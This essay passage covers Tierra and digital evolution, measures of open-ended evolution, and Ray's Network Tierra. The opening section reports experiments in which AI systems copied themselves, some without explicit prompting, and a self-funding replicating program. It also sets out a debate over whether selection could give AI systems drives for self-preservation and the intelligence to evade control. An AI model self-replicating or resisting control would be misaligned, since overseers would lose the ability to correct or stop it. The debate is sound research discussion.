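Copying is the easiest condition to meet, since a model is a file. People usually do the copying, but in their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, some without explicit prompting, though they note that this ability is not yet a result of evolution. Dogariu and Pouwelse designed a program that pays for the servers it runs on and starts new copies when it has money to spare. They contrast its real costs with the simulated processor time that copying uses in Tierra. So far they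 have tested it only on replicas of the payment network and the server market, with simulated income.

Variation is a greater obstacle. A model that copies its file exactly produces no variants, so it cannot evolve. Random changes to ordinary code would supply variants, but ordinary code, unlike Tierra's language, was not built to survive mutation. Before Tierra, Steen Rasmussen added mutation to a version of Core War, and according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, so many of the resulting programs were unstable that scientific experiments were impossible.

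Hintze's own experiments suggest the same thing. He used small language models that each write out the ordinary code for training the next model. Errors in that code act as mutations. Across three successive generations of 20 offspring each, 43 offspring were exact copies and 17 had errors, all of them lethal. A mutation survived and was inherited only after Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, to the code.

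This is a strong objection to evolution by random changes in code, but AI systems can vary in other ways. Schmidgall's self-replicating programs mutated only in settings such as the size of their neural network and how fast it learned. Over the course of 500 programs, the average time to reproduce fell from 175 seconds to 41. Changes to code also don't have to be random. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar et al., 2026) uses a language model to evolve programs for Core War, whose language Ray had thought unsuited to evolution. The programs became more robust over successive rounds.

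Hintze identifies a different limit. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection tends to reduce the mutation rate. Unlike an organism, a language model could copy itself exactly, which would reduce its mutation rate to zero and stop its evolution.

Most of the dispute is over who or what does the selecting. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) sets out a reply by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, who compare AI development to the domestication of animals. They argue that developers select for obedience and helpfulness, so selection need not favour selfishness. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise predicts that people will decide, at least at first, which systems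 receive computing resources.

The two sides disagree, for instance, about the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites coding agents and tests the new versions. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that benchmarks chosen by people determine which agents have offspring. He also argues that many users selecting for different things are still breeders, even if some have bad intentions.

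Müller and colleagues answer that breeding AI is less safe than breeding animals. Farmers select for traits such as milk yield, which do not help a cow escape, but developers select for intelligence, which could help an AI system evade control. Tests of a complex system's behaviour can also miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry doubts that intelligence brings a desire to escape, and notes that chess programs have become far stronger than people without becoming harder to control. But he accepts that AI systems reproducing without supervision would be dangerous and probably very hard to eradicate.

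Tierra gives some support to each side. Ray did not choose which creatures reproduced, and one lineage doubled its share of processor time through a rule meant to be neutral. But the experimenters kept complete control of the rules, and when Thearling and Ray changed how processors shared time, evolution changed direction. Although they had built the system and could stop it at will, they needed two attempts to get the result they wanted.

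An AI ecosystem could meet all three conditions without producing parasites. Tierra's parasites depended on being able to run a neighbour's code. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) describes a system in which computing, interacting and reproducing all draw on the same limited supply of energy. The system started from random code, and its self-replicating programs evolved stable strategies that did not destroy others, even when they had to earn their energy by solving tasks together.

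## Open-ended evolution, stasis and Network Tierra

Ray's definition of life included open-ended evolution, so by his own standard Tierra's creatures were alive only if their evolution did not stop. Whether it did depends on what one counts, and *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers still do not fully agree on a definition of open-ended evolution.

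The loosest definition of open-ended evolution requires only that new forms keep appearing, which random mutation can achieve without selection. A stricter definition requires new adaptations, meaning forms that last because they work. A third requires individuals to become more complex, as life on earth did between the first replicators and mammals. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2003), remarks that most people equate open-endedness with this growth in complexity, although the two need not go together. He does see a connection, because simple organisms can probably take only a limited number of forms, so a system whose organisms stay simple should run out of new ones.

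### New lengths in long runs

Ray's evidence in 1991 was mostly about new forms. One run of 2.56 billion instructions produced 1,180 size classes. He also ran Tierra for long periods with slices of CPU time proportional to a creature's length, and let template searches extend 10,000 instructions, so that large creatures could evolve if size had any advantage.

In these runs, creatures with lengths in the 80s dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Then, within one or two million instructions, creatures with lengths of about 400 to 800 replaced them. Ray compared this to punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. Among the larger creatures, long periods when one or two lengths dominated alternated with periods of upheaval when none did. At the most chaotic moments, no creature in the soup produced offspring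 of its own length.

When Ray set the slicer to favour large creatures, their lengths usually levelled off in the upper hundreds of instructions. In one run they passed 23,000, and he described that growth as apparently open-ended.

Tierra therefore met the loosest definition of open-ended evolution for as long as Ray watched it. But length is a poor guide to what a creature does, since a creature that gains idle code enters a new size class without doing anything new. In the size-neutral runs, Ray never saw much larger or smaller creatures replace the communities of creatures 400 to 800 instructions long.

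### Counting adaptations

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed a way to count adaptations without having to understand them. They assumed that a kind of organism that lasts is probably well adapted. Each kind, which may be a genotype or a family of fossil species, gets a counter that goes up by one for every unit of time the kind exists. The number of kinds present is the diversity, and the counters give the mean activity:

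mean activity = sum of all the counters / diversity

With counters of this sort, mean activity is the average age of the kinds present. Another statistic, new activity, picks out the kinds that have only just lasted long enough to suggest they are adapted.

Some kinds last by luck, so Bedau and colleagues paired each simulation with a "neutral shadow", in which births and deaths happen at the same moments but the parents and victims are random. They subtracted the shadow's activity from the real run's. They call evolution unbounded if new activity stays positive and diversity keeps growing while mean activity does not, so that new adaptations add to the old ones instead of just replacing them.

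The fossil record since the Cambrian passes this test in two data sets, one of 7,111 families and one of 3,358 families of marine animals. Part of the apparent growth may exist only because recent fossils are easier to find than old ones. Bedau and colleagues tested one artificial system, Echo, which is John Holland's model of agents that fight, trade and mate. Echo showed either no adaptive activity or a bounded amount, depending on its settings.

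Echo differs considerably from Tierra because its agents are strings of letters rather than programs. Bedau's group also used activity counters to follow competition and random drift among genotypes in Evita, a simple Tierra-like system in which assembly-language programs compete for space. *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1998) compared two artificial systems with the fossil record and found that cumulative activity kept increasing only in the fossils. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system of the time was unbounded. That would include Tierra, but their classification includes no measurement of it.

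Tierra could not have passed the test in its usual form anyway, because a soup of 60,000 instructions holds only a few hundred creatures. This limits how many kinds can be alive at once, however many new ones evolve.

Passing the test may not prove much either. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley (1999) built a series of toy models until some showed unbounded activity. He found their success "underwhelming" and concluded that open-endedness must involve something more. A more elaborate system, Geb, also passed, and its designer responded by looking for weaknesses in the test. Bedau and colleagues had themselves pointed out that someone has to decide in advance what kinds to count, so the counters do not directly register the appearance of a new sort of unit, such as a multicellular body. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, raises the same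 objection to most definitions of open-endedness.

### Counting the instructions that matter

Standish did measure Tierra, using the complexity of individual creatures. His measure depends on how many different programs would behave in the same way as a given creature. If *N* programs of length ℓ do so, then, in units of instructions:

complexity = ℓ − log<sub>32</sub> *N*

Suppose 20 of a creature's 80 instructions could be anything without changing its behaviour. Each of the 20 has 32 possibilities, so *N* is 32<sup>20</sup> and the complexity is 60. The measure therefore excludes padding, and a completely random string scores zero.

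Standish tested whether two creatures behaved alike by pairing each with the others from the same run and comparing the outcomes. He could not check every possible program, so he followed chains of harmless mutations for a couple of steps and sampled the rest. Even this limited search took nearly eight years of processor time, spread over many machines.

Standish analysed a size-neutral run of 6 billion instructions. Creatures grew from 80 to 526 instructions long within the first 1.4 billion instructions of the run, but their complexity did not increase. Of the 26 kinds of behaviour he distinguished, the ancestor's was the most complex, at about 70 instructions. A creature of length 397 that appeared after 3.3 billion instructions had a complexity of only 34, so more than nine-tenths of its length was padding. The increase in length that Ray saw, from the 80s to between 400 and 800, may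 have been padding too, though nobody seems to have measured the complexity of those creatures.

In a later pilot study, *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, Standish looked for conditions that favour complexity. Creatures shrink if they all get equal slices of CPU time, but accumulate junk code if the slices are proportional to their size. He therefore varied the exponent *p*, which sets how strongly slice size depends on creature size, between 0.9 and 1 in runs of up to 10 billion instructions. Complexity peaked at a *p* of about 0.95. In the best run, three creatures more complex than the ancestor Ray wrote appeared within the first 50 million instructions, one of them nearly twice as complex. A fourth appeared after 4.1 billion, and only simple ones arose from then on. Standish found no sign of open-ended growth in complexity.

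He also tested whether the random number generator was limiting complexity. An ordinary generator is a short algorithm, and an algorithm cannot create information, so a run can never contain more information than the system started with. A generator that drew on physical noise in the computer gave slightly higher complexity, but the difference was probably not statistically significant. The limit exists but seems too high to explain the result, because the starting information includes all of Tierra's software, which is far longer than any of these creatures.

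Standish suggested that it might be better to measure whole communities. He noted that there is little clear evidence that individual organisms have become more complex since the Cambrian, whereas the diversity of life has grown enormously. Ray made a similar distinction in *Evolution of Complexity* (2000), where he thought one could argue that Tierra's community became more complex for a while. The individual creatures generally did not, and in the end Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis".

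By Ray's 1991 definition, that would mean Tierra was not alive. He had by then dropped the requirement that evolution be open-ended, and *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation* (1998) treats evolution itself as the defining property of life.

### A reserve for digital organisms

Ray thought the soup was too simple an environment. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) explains that on one machine a program of 20 to 60 instructions that copies itself quickly will beat any more elaborate program, because programs gain nothing by doing anything else. Taylor made a related criticism in *Creativity in Evolution*, that the designers of such systems had thought hard about how individuals reproduce but said little about how to construct the environment.

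In 1993 Ray was on leave from Delaware, working at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto. According to the California Academy of Sciences (1994), he estimated that a single computer with a complex enough environment would cost $300 million. He proposed using the Internet instead. Thousands of people would run Tierra in the background on their own computers, and creatures would move between these machines.

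The processor time available on such a network would vary by place and hour. Machines are used less at night, so creatures might migrate around the planet to stay in the dark. They would do better if they could sense local conditions, and they would have to avoid all crowding onto the best machine. Ray hoped that these conditions would be enough to start complexity growing, and that the creatures' adaptations to one another would then keep it growing. He pointed to rain forests on white sand, where hundreds of thousands of species live in a physical environment of little more than sand, air, water and sunlight, and most of their adaptations are to each other.

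The proposal also changed Ray's plan for getting useful software. He would let programs evolve freely, look among them for anything useful, and domesticate it, instead of breeding them towards a chosen goal. He argued that people know how to turn poor wild corn into good corn, but nobody who had seen only algae could have imagined corn, let alone bred algae into it. The software would be "neutered" before sale so that it could not multiply.

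The security design extended the containment of the original Tierra. A creature was still only data on a real machine, and the Tierra program that carried it across the network did not evolve. Ray compared that program to e-mail software, which safely carries messages from people nobody controls. The *Network Tierra FAQ* adds that creatures could not reach a computer's disk or the rest of its memory. They also could not choose an arbitrary destination, because the system replaced any network address they produced with the closest match among the participating machines. Sun Microsystems hired Tsutomu Shimomura, the security expert known for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to review the project.

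### Ten cells and an apocalypse

Ray modelled the experiment on the origin of multicellular life. Each cell is one of a creature's processors, or threads in programming terms. All of a creature's cells share the same code, as a body's cells share the same DNA, and cells that execute different parts of it are of different types. In Thearling and Ray's earlier creatures, all the processors did the same job. This time Ray built a division of labour into the seed and tested whether evolution would keep it and add to it.

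The seed had 320 instructions and ten cells. Two reproductive cells each copied half of the code. Eight sensory cells each collected data about a different machine, including its speed and how many creatures lived on it. They then compared the data in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, to find the machine with the most processor time per creature. In the next round, they compared the winner with seven more machines. When a daughter was ready, the mother sent it to the best machine found so far.

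Small creatures that stayed on one machine and copied themselves quickly could still have taken over. To prevent this, Ray added what he called the apocalypse, which killed everything on a machine at random intervals, so only lineages that moved between machines could last. Ray's *Network Tierra* (1998) describes tests on about 150 machines in Japan, the United States, Belgium, England and Switzerland. Tierra ran at low priority and slept for ten minutes whenever someone touched the keyboard or mouse.

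### What evolved on the network

For more than a year, evolution kept eliminating the division of labour. In the first tests, in 1996, the network lost over 90 per cent of migrating creatures, and their descendants soon stopped migrating. Ray's colleague Joseph Hart fixed the problem in October. In November, creatures with a single sensory cell stopped comparing machines and worked down the list in order. By the end of the four-day run, a sampled creature had no sensory cell at all. A December test on about 140 machines had a similar result, with creatures moving at random.

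Ray suspected that one sensory cell could not examine enough machines and introduced the eight-celled version in January 1997. Selection removed this version too, usually within a day. The reproductive cells tended to multiply up to the limit of 256.

In February someone also complained that Tierra was causing network congestion, and Ray went back to testing inside ATR. In a full-scale test in August, Tierra accounted for up to half the traffic in and out of some sites. The 1995 proposal had included a promise to limit such traffic, but the ordinary level of activity turned out to be too high.

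In early November 1997, Hart found errors in the sensory system. One of them made every creature start at the top of the list of machines, so creatures sensed only about the first fifteen, even on a network of 150. Selection had discarded sensing because it was nearly useless. After the repair, Ray started a run on sixty machines within ATR, and the sensory cells survived.

Ray (1998) reports in *Functional Sensory System* that they now persisted indefinitely. Both tissues stayed small, with 4 to 32 cells, and creatures evolved various ways to choose a destination. Several times, evolution duplicated a gene, each tissue used one copy, and the copies gradually diverged. Biologists think this process is important in the evolution of complex genomes.

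Ray wanted the cell types to survive under natural selection and the number of types to increase. By February 1998 he had achieved the first goal but not the second. The survival of the cell types was an advance over the earlier tests, but selection was preserving a division of labour that Ray had designed. The duplicated genes came closer to what he was looking for.

In *Evolution of Complexity*, Ray reported a third cell type, which arose when the sensory tissue split into two tissues that shared its work. He called it a first indication that the network could produce the kind of increase he wanted. The evidence is thin, because he gives no details of the new tasks and does not say how often the split occurred. One additional cell type is also far less than a Cambrian explosion. Automatic analysis could show that cells were executing different code, but a person had to judge whether the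 difference mattered.

Ray does not seem to have announced an end to the project. The latest dated activity on the Tierra home page is the release of version 6.02, for networks and for single machines, on 26 March 2004. The tests he described never grew from about 150 machines to the thousands he had proposed.

### Rewards for tasks, and life without a seed

Avida's designers supplied the missing complexity by rewarding a series of computing tasks, and the creatures did become more complex. Standish (1999), in *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra*, notes the objection that Avida's creatures did not interact directly, so evolution needed an outside task to keep from stagnating. In Tierra, creatures set tasks for one another. Avida's rewards also made evolution depend on the tasks the experimenter chose, and Standish counts Avida among the systems that eventually stopped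 producing novelty.

Ray deliberately started with a hand-written replicator, reasoning that one should show that a system can support something before asking how it arises. Other researchers removed this ancestor. In the 1990s Andrew Pargellis used a derivative of Tierra to study how replicators arise spontaneously and then evolve. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2024) obtained self-replicating programs from random code by repeatedly joining pairs of short programs, running them and separating them again. These experiments show that replicators can arise without being designed, at least in a language that someone has designed, but how long they continue to evolve is a separate question.

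### Whether anyone has achieved it since

No artificial system has settled the question. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) still calls open-ended evolution a fundamental challenge and says most artificial evolutionary systems plateau in complexity. *Hash Chemistry* (2026) presents minimal models meant to show complexity growing through evolution.

Some machine learning researchers have changed the definition instead. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts one by Hughes and colleagues, under which a system is open-ended if it produces things that an observer finds both novel and learnable. Television static is excluded because there is nothing in it to learn. This definition has the advantage of not fixing in advance what sort of novelty counts, but observers may disagree about whether a system is open-ended. Tierra's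 parasites and hyper-parasites would have qualified for Ray, who was surprised by them and could work out how they functioned, but a soup in permanent stasis would not.

Language models have given such experiments a richer starting point than Tierra's 32 instructions. The agents in *TerraLingua* have no preset goals and shape their own activity. This removes one limit on what can appear, but it does not show that new things will keep appearing. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, in which Core War programs compete, is closer to Tierra. But as the programs became more robust, those from separate runs also behaved more alike, as if converging on one good general strategy.
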